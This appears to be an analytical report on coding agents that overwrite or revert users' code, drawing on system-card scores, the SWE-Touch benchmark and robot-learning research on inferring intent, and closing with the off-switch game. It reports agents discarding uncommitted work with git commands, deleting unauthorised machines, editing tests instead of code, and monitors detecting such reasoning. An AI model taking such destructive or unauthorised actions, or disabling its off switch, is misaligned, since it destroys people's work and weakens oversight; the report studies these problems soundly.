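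The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successful and failed runs, and an agent usually had to oppose the edit to finish the repair, so these figures are not natural rates. The repair succeeded in 46 of the 64 runs where the agent opposed the edit. Across the nine models, those that more often challenged the edit in their failed runs tended to lose fewer repairs overall. Developers who train or choose agents by whether the tests pass will favour agents that overrule the user if the user's edits in those tests are mostly faulty.

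In one run, GPT-5.5 instead said it would inspect the existing changes first, so that it could build on the user's code "without accidentally reverting anything". The repair failed, but a programmer whose edit was sound would want this caution.

An agent may also reject an edit because it does not believe the message came from the user. In a run on the web framework Django, Claude Opus 4.8 described the user's messages as text injected into a command's output, a common attack on agents. It ignored all three messages and wrote its own fix but never removed the user's code, so the file ended up with three copies of the faulty edit. Some of the opposition that Tan and colleagues measured may therefore reflect suspicion of an attack. A clearer channel for the user's messages would help in such cases, but not when an agent accepts that the message is from the user and still prefers the test.

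A user may have written the tests deliberately. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that changed what a test checked for instead of repairing the program, which undoes a decision about how the program should behave.

Like a test, an instruction file can lead an agent to overwrite working code. In one of the projects that Xu and Wu built, Codex CLI read a working set of named values, then replaced it with plain text to comply with an outdated instruction file. The original tests could no longer load the code they needed. When the researchers added their sentence giving existing code precedence, none of the Codex runs rewrote existing code, so an explicit priority was enough to prevent the rewrites in this case.

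OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they encountered a user's edits. It doesn't explain the increase or say how large it was. Old copies of files are unlikely to be the whole cause, because an agent that has seen an edit has at least some current information about the file. The observation fits better with agents tidying edits away or overruling them. OpenAI responded by changing both the model's training and its instructions.

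### Undoing too much with Git

Sometimes an agent means to undo only its own work but picks a command that also undoes the user's. Suppose the last commit contains a timeout of 30, the user has changed it to 60 without committing, and the agent has since added an experimental setting to the same file. The experiment fails, so the agent runs `git restore` on the file. The command restores Git's stored version, which removes both the experimental setting and the user's change to the timeout. The agent may never have read the 60, and the command prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent gets no sign that it has discarded the user's change.

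`git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to every file that Git tracks, and `git clean` can delete files that Git does not track yet, such as the programmer's new notes. OpenAI's system card warns that simple requests like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run such commands.

In several reports, the user had asked the agent to commit only some of their changes. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the user gave the agent a list of changed files and told it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on those files, which kept them out of the commit by discarding their changes, including several new bibliography entries. In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a user asked for a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared project) containing only the interface changes, and lost the rest of the uncommitted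 work. The reply said that the model should first have set that work aside or made a backup.

These agents knew that other changes existed, because the request mentioned or implied them. They needed better judgement about what a command would affect, or a tool that could undo only their own edits. In *Cursor has been reverting changes committed multiple times*, the agent afterwards accurately listed six files whose uncommitted changes it had wiped out with `git restore`. It could evidently work out the command's effect, but did so only after running it.

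The software around the model can run the same commands. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user lost all uncommitted changes about two and a half hours into a session that had modified more than 25 files, and the agent continued without detecting the loss. Cursor's staff replied that an internal operation of the editor appeared to have run the commands without asking for confirmation. The user could probably recover the work, because `git stash` stores changes instead of deleting them. Giving the model better information or judgement would not have prevented this loss, because the model had not chosen the commands.

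## How often do AI agents overwrite or revert user changes?

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers plant changes in a project, have an agent work on it and check whether the changes are still there afterward. The result depends heavily on the agent's task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, failed to protect a simulated user's work about 10% of the time in one test and 43% of the time in another. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, so programmers can't use either figure to estimate how often they will lose work.

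### OpenAI's overwrite scores

Both figures come from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model to describe its safety testing. In OpenAI's destructive-actions evaluation, a coding agent carries out a task in a project that contains a user's changes. The overwrite-avoidance score measures how reliably the agent leaves those changes intact.

In a harder test, the agent works for a long time in a project that also contains a simulated user's work, and then has to undo its own changes. Suppose our programmer decides she doesn't want the spreadsheet export after all and asks the agent to remove it. To succeed, the agent must remove the export code and its setting but leave her 60-second timeout. Using `git restore` as a shortcut would erase the timeout too. OpenAI calls success on this test "perfect reversion", meaning the agent reverted only its own work.

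| Model | Overwrite avoidance | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A model can improve on one test while getting worse on the other. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided overwriting users' changes during ordinary tasks much more reliably than its predecessor. But when it had to clean up its own changes, it preserved the user's work less often than its predecessor (0.08 against 0.18) and almost never got the clean-up exactly right.

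Most of the rise in perfect reversion from 0.09 to 0.52 came between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, when perfect reversion went up by 0.34 but preservation of the user's work went up by only 0.04. If a perfect reversion requires the user's work to survive, as the name suggests, then GPT-5.4 Thinking kept the user's work but failed to remove all of its own in about 35% of runs, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.5. The improvement between these two models was therefore mostly in removing their own work, not in protecting the user's. The large gain in protecting the user's work came one model earlier.

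In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a second score, which counts a run as a success only if the agent also completes the task correctly. The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
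| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score matters because an agent that does nothing would score 1 for avoidance. Its combined score would be 0, and our programmer would still have her 60 but no spreadsheet export. GPT-5.5 and Sol each finished the task and preserved the user's changes in fewer than half of their runs. In the runs where they left the user's changes alone, GPT-5.5 finished the task 50% of the time and Sol 53% (the combined score divided by the avoidance score). Sol's slightly higher completion rate in those runs made up for overwriting changes more often.

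OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. The difference looks larger when measured by failures, since Sol overwrote user changes in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, an increase of about two fifths. But OpenAI gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. A five-point gap could easily be chance with 200 tasks per model, but would probably be real with 1,000.

### Why the two cards don't form one series

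GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in April and 0.88 in July. OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. That accounts for small shifts like this one, but the test conditions also changed. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested and released its models with extra instructions to keep them from overwriting users' changes. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without those instructions.

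It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 still had those instructions when OpenAI tested it again in July. If it did, the July table compares a model that had a reminder with three that did not, and the reminder may explain part of the gap. The comparison might still be useful to someone who cares how the product behaves as sold, but it would not show whether the newer model is more careful in itself.

The difference between GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88 in April and Sol's 0.83 in July therefore does not establish that OpenAI's agents became more destructive. OpenAI warns in the July card that changes in graders and datasets make scores from separate cards hard to compare directly. That warning is about a different evaluation, on disallowed content, but similar changes could also affect overwrite scores. Comparisons within one table are safer, though the models may not all have received the same instructions.

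### GPT-6 Astra and the workplace test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced a more capable model in September, but its model-safety section does not include the overwrite score, which the two earlier cards reported there. The same section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, also omits it. The models in the April and July tables were no longer the company's newest by November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared.

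The Astra card reports that Astra took a "destructive action" in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test does not specifically measure whether agents overwrite or revert user changes. In the test, agents operate browsers and workplace applications such as email, messaging, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar-looking items that an agent could confuse, but every task had a safe way to finish. Deleting the wrong one of two similar customer records would presumably count as destructive even if no user had ever edited the record.

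GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of the workplace cases but overwrote users' changes in 17% of the coding runs. Results on one test are therefore a poor guide to results on the other, so Astra's 0.0% in the workplace cases can't be converted into an overwrite-avoidance score of 1.

The comparison with Sol also depends on whether the models are given OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells an agent when it must stop and get the user's approval. The figures above are for models without it. With the policy, which users get by default, all four models in the table scored 0.0% for destructive actions. Astra still had unintended outcomes in fewer cases than Sol (3.0% against 8.0%), but the difference was in other categories, such as unauthorised messages.

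OpenAI still tests whether coding agents mishandle protected user changes as part of its research on monitoring, in which a second model reads an agent's written reasoning and tries to detect misbehaviour. In July, OpenAI found that Sol's destructive behaviour was much easier to detect than GPT-5.5's, because Sol more openly described plans to delete, revert or modify existing work. OpenAI adds that this doesn't necessarily mean Sol behaved destructively more often. Sol's stated plans do suggest that some of these losses didn't happen because the agent was working from an outdated copy of a file, since an agent that writes about reverting existing work has noticed that the work exists.

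The trend went the other way with Astra, whose misbehaviour in this test was harder for the monitor to detect than Sol's. OpenAI excluded results based on fewer than three cases of the misbehaviour, and compared the two models only on tests where both had enough cases at most reasoning settings. The test of user changes met this standard, so Astra still mishandled users' changes in some runs, although the comparison does not show how often.

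### A loss inside OpenAI

OpenAI also examines what its agents do for its own staff. An automated monitor's summary describes a case from July in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). Sol couldn't find them where it looked. Without asking, it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed their worktrees (working copies of a project's files). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

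The user gave a clear instruction, and the agent had enough information to see that it could not follow the instruction. OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. The agent here deleted a whole workspace, while the one in the timeout story restored an old value, but either action could destroy the only copy of someone's uncommitted work. This is a single case, and it is unclear from the summary whether any work was lost.

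Before releasing a new model, OpenAI simulates its deployment to estimate how common serious misbehaviour will be. It takes real conversations between employees and a coding agent, removes the last turn, and has the new model produce it instead. Another model imitates the tools' responses. A monitor then rates the result for severity from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

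In the simulation for Astra, which covered 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. The tasks come from actual work, so these rates are closer to ordinary use than any score from a test with a planted change. However, OpenAI cautions that its internal use differs from customers' use, and the flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour. The four examples it published for Astra concern credentials, permissions and bypassed safeguards, not lost edits.

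The method is also badly suited to finding a reverted timeout. Restoring the timeout to 30 seconds would rarely seem serious enough for severity 3. OpenAI also identifies misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning. If an agent writes out an old copy of the configuration file without detecting the user's edit, its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious.

### How SWE-Touch plants a faulty edit

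SWE-Touch is an experiment in which a simulated user interferes with a bug repair. Tan and colleagues built it from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. About half the tasks come from the web framework Django.

The researchers first had to find code that an agent was likely to work on, because an edit anywhere else would not be a useful test. They had three models attempt every task and looked for lines that all the attempts had changed or, if there were none, lines they had all read. They then gave a separate agent, running on GPT-5.5, the bug report, the code, these locations and the known correct fix, and asked it to write a small edit that looked sensible but rested on a mistaken belief about how the code worked. The resulting edits changed an average of seven lines, usually in a single file.

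Each edit then had to satisfy three conditions. Let V be 1 if the tests that exposed the bug now pass, and 0 if any still fails. The researchers required

V(edit) = 0, V(fix) = 1, V(edit + fix) = 0

The first condition rules out edits that solve the task by themselves, and the second confirms that the known fix works. The third is meant to prevent an agent from succeeding by adding the right fix and ignoring the edit.

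They obtained a usable edit for 192 of the 200 tasks and sent only messages for the other eight. In 150 of the 192 cases, the known fix still applied on top of the edit, but the tests failed. In the remaining 42, the fix no longer applied cleanly. This is weaker evidence of a conflict, because an agent writing its own fix might have kept the user's lines.

During the test, software tracks which code the agent reads and changes. When the agent reaches the relevant lines, the software applies the edit and sends a message in the user's name. GPT-4o writes the message, playing a user who is "mistaken, not malicious". The software can do this up to three times with the same edit, and the messages grow firmer. In the second, the user adds that they have already checked this part of the code.

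The software inserted the edit all three times in 4,426 of the 5,399 scored runs. In 346 runs it never inserted the edit, for instance because the agent never reached the relevant code. Tan and colleagues kept those runs in the results, so the average loss they report is, if anything, too small. Claude Opus 4.8 often received fewer than three edits because it discarded the edit and rewrote the code, which left the software nowhere to insert the edit again.

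### What happened to nine models

The table shows the percentage of bugs that each model repaired, averaged over three runs. The last column covers only the bugs that a model could usually repair on its own, and shows the share it still usually repaired when the user interfered.

| Model | Working alone | With the faulty edit | Change in points | Repairs retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 | 95.0% |
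| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 | 96.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 | 87.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 | 81.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 | 60.8% |

With interference, scores fell by an average of 7.7 points, with losses ranging from 1.3 to 16.5 depending on the model. The two best models' losses are hard to distinguish from chance, since their scores varied by about a point between runs anyway. Among the other models, the score without interference doesn't predict the loss well. MiniMax M2.7, for example, had the third-best score without interference but fell to eighth with it, behind its predecessor.

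Some of the changes in individual task results are also noise. If a task counts as solved when at least two of a model's three runs solve it, the faulty edits turned 215 successes into failures, but 71 tasks went from failure to success. An edit that conflicts with the right answer may still help an agent by showing it where to look.

The average loss also depends on the kind of task. On 25 much larger tasks from each of two other collections, the nine models lost an average of 4.9 points on one and 3.4 on the other. The two leading models were less stable on one of these collections, DeepSWE, where Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8. These figures are rough because 25 tasks with two runs each make only 50 runs, so 10 points is five runs. Several of the weaker models solved almost nothing on DeepSWE to begin with, so their scores could barely fall.

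Tan and colleagues also tested the edits and the messages separately, in a single run with each of four models. Messages alone did little harm, and two models improved slightly. Silent edits, which most resemble our programmer changing her timeout without telling the agent, lowered scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points. With both edits and messages, GLM 5.1 did better than with silent edits, but the other three models did slightly worse. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that announcing an edit helps an agent handle it, at least when the announcement is confident and wrong.

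In 526 of the runs with a faulty user edit, a model failed a task it could otherwise solve. In most of these failures (63.3%), the model deferred too much to the user and kept the faulty code. That is about 333 runs, or 6% of all the runs with a faulty edit. In another 13.9% of the failures, the model replaced the user's code with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected the code in one place but not in the code connected to it.

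Given the same edits and messages, the models differed sharply in how often they removed or revised the user's edit. Even in the runs they failed, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 79.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 52.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two MiniMax models did so less than a fifth of the time.

GPT-5.5 had several roles in the experiment. It helped to locate the code, wrote the faulty edits, sorted the failures into categories and competed as one of the nine models. It also had the smallest loss. A model might find it easier to see through an edit that it could have written itself, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and the others may be partly an effect of the design. The sorting seems less of a worry, because the judges did not see which model had produced a run, and two separate judgements agreed on the main cause in 93.9% of cases. (Both judges were GPT-5.5, however, so they could share the same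 errors.)

### When keeping the edit is the wrong answer

An agent that leaves the user's changes alone passes OpenAI's overwrite test but usually fails in SWE-Touch, even though the user there has told it to stop reverting the edit. No blanket rule would therefore work well on both tests.

GPT-5.5 did well on both tests. It avoided overwriting user changes in about 90% of OpenAI's runs, yet it worked against the user's final edit in nine of its ten sampled SWE-Touch runs. This may be because it tends to leave edits alone when they are unrelated to its task and remove them when they interfere with it. That would be reasonable if the interfering edits are mostly wrong, as they always are in SWE-Touch.

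But a sound edit can also block an agent's task. For example, the programmer's 60 conflicts with an old test that expects 30, and the test needs to change. Suppose that 20 of every 100 edits that block an agent's task are faulty (an invented figure), and that the agent overrules 90% of those. If it also overrules 90% of the sound edits, it removes 18 faulty edits and destroys 72 sound ones. If it overrules only 10% of the sound edits, it destroys 8. SWE-Touch measures how agents treat the faulty edits, so it cannot distinguish between these two agents, although the first would be much worse to work with. OpenAI's test measures how often agents overwrite users' changes, but it is unclear from its published descriptions whether those changes block the task.

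Tan and colleagues came closest to filling the gap with their comparison run, in which the user's edit was a small, correct step towards the fix. The seven models in that run repaired 75.0% of the bugs, against 75.1% without any edit. The edit may often have come too late to help, since it arrived only after the agent had already changed that code. The repair rate can't show whether the agents kept the user's correct edits, because an agent could have discarded them all, written the same fix itself and got the same score.

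### The rate in ordinary use

None of these studies measures how often an agent undoes a user's deliberate change in everyday work. The closest figure comes from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. Tan and colleagues calculated that users had changed the project's files in 59.0% of coding sessions. This doesn't show that the agent then wrote to the same file or undid anything. The other 41% of sessions aren't free of risk either, because an agent can also destroy uncommitted work from before the session began.

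*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark built from recorded sessions, but it leaves out this kind of conflict. Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions, 5,851 of them from SWE-chat, and turned 109 into tasks that new agents can repeat. A simulated user asks questions, corrects the agent and adds requirements when the original user would have done so, but it only sends messages and never edits the files. Wu and colleagues also removed sessions in which the human had written most of the final change, because they wanted to test agents on work that an agent had substantially done. This filter suits their purpose, but it discards many of the sessions in which an agent had the most human work to overwrite.

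The tests also differ from everyday use in the software around the model. In SWE-Touch, every model worked through the same simple program, which only let it run shell commands, so the results don't reflect the checks on file writes or the editor faults found in commercial products.

Session length also matters. OpenAI tested dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, on a chain of related tasks whose permissions changed along the way. Moderate oversteps, such as an edit to a shared document that the task didn't call for, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. These oversteps were not necessarily reversions, but an agent that works all day has more chances to undo something than one that fixes a single bug.

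Researchers could estimate the everyday rate from recordings like SWE-chat's by checking whether each user edit was still there after the agent's next write to the same file. The hard part would be deciding which lost edits to count. Users often ask an agent to rework what they have just written, so counting every lost edit would give too high a rate. Relying on complaints would miss some reversions, because a programmer whose timeout has gone back to 30 may not find out until a large report fails.

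## How can a system tell a deliberate change from an accident?

A system can't observe what its user intended. It can observe what she did and compare two explanations, that she meant the change or that it was a slip. Odds are a convenient way to keep score. For each new piece of evidence,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | deliberate) / P(evidence | accidental)

Suppose that four in five of the changes people make by hand to numbers in configuration files are deliberate. The odds that the programmer meant her 60 are then 4 to 1. The agent changes it back to 30 anyway, and she changes it to 60 again. If she meant the first change, say she would do this with probability 0.9. If the first change was an accident, the same accident would have to happen twice, so say 0.05. The repeat is 18 times likelier if the change was deliberate, which moves the odds to 72 to 1. The probability that she meant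 it has gone from 80% to almost 99%. (I.e. the evidence is strong even though the numbers are invented, because few accidents happen twice in the same way.)

A third 60 should not multiply the odds that the change was deliberate by 18 again. Most accidents that produce the same value twice come from something like a forgotten script, which would write it a third time too. Even if later repeats count for much less, the Lion Air captain's 21 corrections left little doubt that they were deliberate.

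A user who does nothing after a reversion is harder to interpret. If she always notices reversions, her silence has probability 0.1 if she meant the 60 and 0.95 if she didn't, so the odds that she meant it fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1. But if the agent doesn't mention the reversion and she notices only one in ten, those probabilities become 0.91 and 0.995, and the odds fall only to about 3.7 to 1. A repeat of the change is still equally strong evidence, because she has to notice the reversion to repeat the change, whether or not she meant it the first time, and the chance of noticing cancels out. An agent that reverts changes without reporting them can therefore learn almost nothing from users who don't object, though it can still learn from those who do.

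Repetition also comes late, since the agent must undo the change once to get it. If the odds are 4 to 1 that the change was deliberate, that first reversion harms the user four times out of five. Several weaker cues are available earlier. People notice many slips as they make them, so a 60 that is still there after an hour of work on the same file is more likely to be deliberate than one typed a second ago. A change that took several steps, such as opening a file, finding a line, editing it and saving, is also less likely to be an accident than a single keypress. A change that alters one value and leaves the file valid looks less like an accident than a paragraph pasted into the middle of a setting. If the programmer also changed a test to expect 60, an accident would require two slips that happened to agree. A comment that explains the change, such as "large reports take 45 seconds", is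 almost conclusive evidence that it was deliberate.

Multiplying the ratios for several cues is valid only if the cues are independent. One careless search-and-replace can put the same wrong number in ten files, and those ten edits are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The cues also distinguish deliberate changes from slips, but a deliberate change can still be a mistake. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user deliberately repeated an incorrect edit.

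### Learning from a push

Robot arms have traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance to correct. Suppose an arm carrying a mug to a table holds it too high, and someone pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm gives way like a spring. When the person lets go, it returns to its planned path, and the mug is too high again.

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what it should be doing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of the same work, explained that treating a push as a random disturbance means assigning it the same probability whatever the person wants. The ratio in the odds formula is then always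 1, so no number of pushes can change the odds.

Their robot rates a path by its features, such as how close the mug stays to the table, and gives each feature a weight. The designers supply the features, but only the person knows the right weights. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and takes the result as the path the person intended. It then adjusts the weights:

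θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose closeness to the table scores 0.2 on the planned path and 0.6 on the intended one. With α at 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The robot then replans with the new weights, and if the weight on closeness has risen enough, it keeps the mug low after the person lets go.

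Ten people tried this method and ordinary impedance control on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. With learning, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.10 with learning and 1.70 without. They did not find the robot more predictable with learning (4.70, against 4.90 without). One participant reported that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode", which is similar to what pilots said about their autopilots.

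The robot began every task with a wrong weight, and the researchers had shown participants the right path and told them to correct the arm, so nearly every push was a deliberate correction. The study shows that learning helps when people push the robot deliberately, but it can't show whether a robot could recognise an accidental bump. The update rule can't distinguish the two, so an accidental bump changes the weights just as a deliberate push does.

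### When only part of an action is deliberate

Even a deliberate push usually includes accidental changes. Someone who pushes a seven-jointed arm towards the table may also tilt the mug, and under the rule above, the robot then learns that the mug should be both lower and more tilted. In 2018 the same group proposed updating one feature at a time. The abstract of that work appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most, treats it as the one the person meant to change, and updates only its weight. If closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and the tilt by 0.1, only the weight on closeness changes.

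Losey and colleagues first tested this on a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their body by accident. On average, this person had to correct the robot that updated one thing at a time during 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for the robot that updated everything at once. The two robots behaved identically with a simulated person who made perfect corrections.

The results with twelve real people were more mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this method preserved the angle better but learned the height less well. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much pushing they needed. With the one-at-a-time robot, though, people made fewer corrections that moved a weight in the wrong direction, and they reported less need to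 undo what the robot had learned. A system can therefore create work for its user by treating too much of an action as deliberate, as well as too little.

The rule for choosing the intended feature would need care in other settings. Suppose the programmer changes her timeout and her editor, on saving, also converts every tab in the file to spaces. The rule would select the conversion, which is the biggest change in the file but one she never thought about. The robot partly avoids this problem because its designers scaled all the features to be equally sensitive, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a timeout with two hundred lines of white space.

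Both rules also treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead looks for connections among several corrections. This again uses consistency as a cue. For example, a raised timeout and an updated test make more sense together than separately.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes a way to get clearer evidence from a person's corrections. When someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from whatever is next to the laptop, so the robot can't tell which object mattered. Instead, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

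In one test, a robot had to learn to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of the learning models picked out the laptop from corrections to the robot's arm. From edits to the scene, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method failed. Ngui and colleagues made the example corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it isn't known whether ordinary people would move the right things. The same principle applies to code. If the programmer commits her new timeout by itself, the change has far fewer possible explanations than if she commits it with forty others.

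### When no known purpose explains the change

All these rules assume that the robot's list of features includes what the person wants to correct. Suppose the list includes distance to the table but not the angle of the cup, and someone pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. The push will probably also move the arm up or down a little, so the robot changes the weight it gives to distance to the table, and the person has to correct that as well.

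Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, added a test of whether any purpose known to the robot explains the push. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and compares this with the actual one:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

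Here u is the actual push, u* the gentlest equivalent, k the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ a constant that sets the penalty on effort. A high β means that the person pushed efficiently for some known purpose. Suppose the actual push has a squared strength of 25. If the gentlest equivalent has 24, the difference is 1. If it has only 4, the difference is 21, and β is 21 times smaller than in the first case. In the second case, most of the effort went into something the robot has no feature for.

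The robot uses β to estimate the probability p that a known feature explains the push, based on earlier pushes by people whose instructions the researchers knew. It then multiplies the size of its update by p. When p = 1, the robot follows the ordinary rule, and when p = 0, the push doesn't change the weights.

Twelve people compared the two rules. When they corrected something on the robot's list, the rules did not differ significantly in how far the arm's path ended up from the desired one. When they corrected something not on the list, the new rule brought the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one, and people reported less unintended learning. Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ between the rules. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still hasn't learned what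 the person wanted.

I think the obvious use of this test is dangerous in a system that might undo its user's work, and the report's running example shows why.

An agent that doesn't know about the 45-second reports won't find a purpose on its list that explains a 60-second timeout. If it discards whatever it can't explain, it will revert the very changes that users made because they knew something it didn't. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss such corrections, but that a robot sharing a task with a person might stop and ask for clarification. Asking is much better suited to an agent editing a configuration file.

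The test can also fail in the other direction, when an unknown purpose happens to resemble a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a purpose missing from the robot's list. Some of the paths also kept clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A longer list of possible purposes makes such a chance match more likely.

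This is a serious problem for language models, which have no fixed list and can produce a plausible reason for almost any edit. For instance, Mediratta and colleagues' agents often mistook another agent's edits for failed attempts at the request they had been given themselves, and conflicts fell sharply once each agent received the other's request. This suggests that a coding agent interprets an edit better when it is told the purpose than when it has to guess, although the study did not measure whether agents correctly inferred a person's intention.

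Work on corrections also depends on assumptions about when people make them. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Fitzgerald, 2025) lists three: people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the goal, they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary, and they trade off precision against effort. If the second assumption is false, a person may let a bad motion continue because they expect it to turn out well, and the robot would be wrong to count this as approval.

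### Evidence in the way people leave things

A system may have evidence of what its users want before any of them corrects it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been living or working in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, so they probably don't want it broken.

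Their algorithm considers different sets of preferences that a person, Alice, might have. For each one, it works out how likely she would have been to leave the world in its present state:

P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(history | preferences)

For each set of preferences, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the present state. It looks for the preferences that make this total highest, then combines them with the task that the robot has been given.

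Shah and colleagues compared the new algorithm with two penalties for side effects in a set of small simulated worlds. One world contained a toy train running round a track. A penalty for any departure from the starting state made the robot break the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. With the new algorithm, the robot left the train alone because it inferred that Alice didn't want the train broken and didn't care where on the track it was. In another world, two apples lay in a basket near some trees and the robot had no stated task. With the new algorithm, the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked them. With either penalty, it left the apples on the trees.

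The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so its condition was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. The same limit applies to a project's files. If programmers have edited the lines around a timeout for years and left it at 60, they probably want that value, but a default of 30 in a file that nobody has opened is no evidence of what they want.

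These worlds were tiny, and the algorithm relied on a complete model of how they worked to tell what people had caused from what would have happened anyway. A coding agent has no such model of a company, but it often has the project's version history, so it has to guess less about the past than the robot did. How much that history helps depends on how the agent reads it.

### When an act should count as information

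Good evidence of what a person meant is not always a good reason to defer to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this in a simple model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human.

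Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows U and always allows the good action and stops the bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working. If the human instead presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

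Now let the human choose correctly with probability q, whichever way U turns out. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4

which exceeds 2 when q is above 0.6. That is also the robot's own probability that the action is good, and this is no coincidence. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting should defer whenever the human is more likely to be right than it is. If it is 95% confident, the human has to be right more than 95% of the time.

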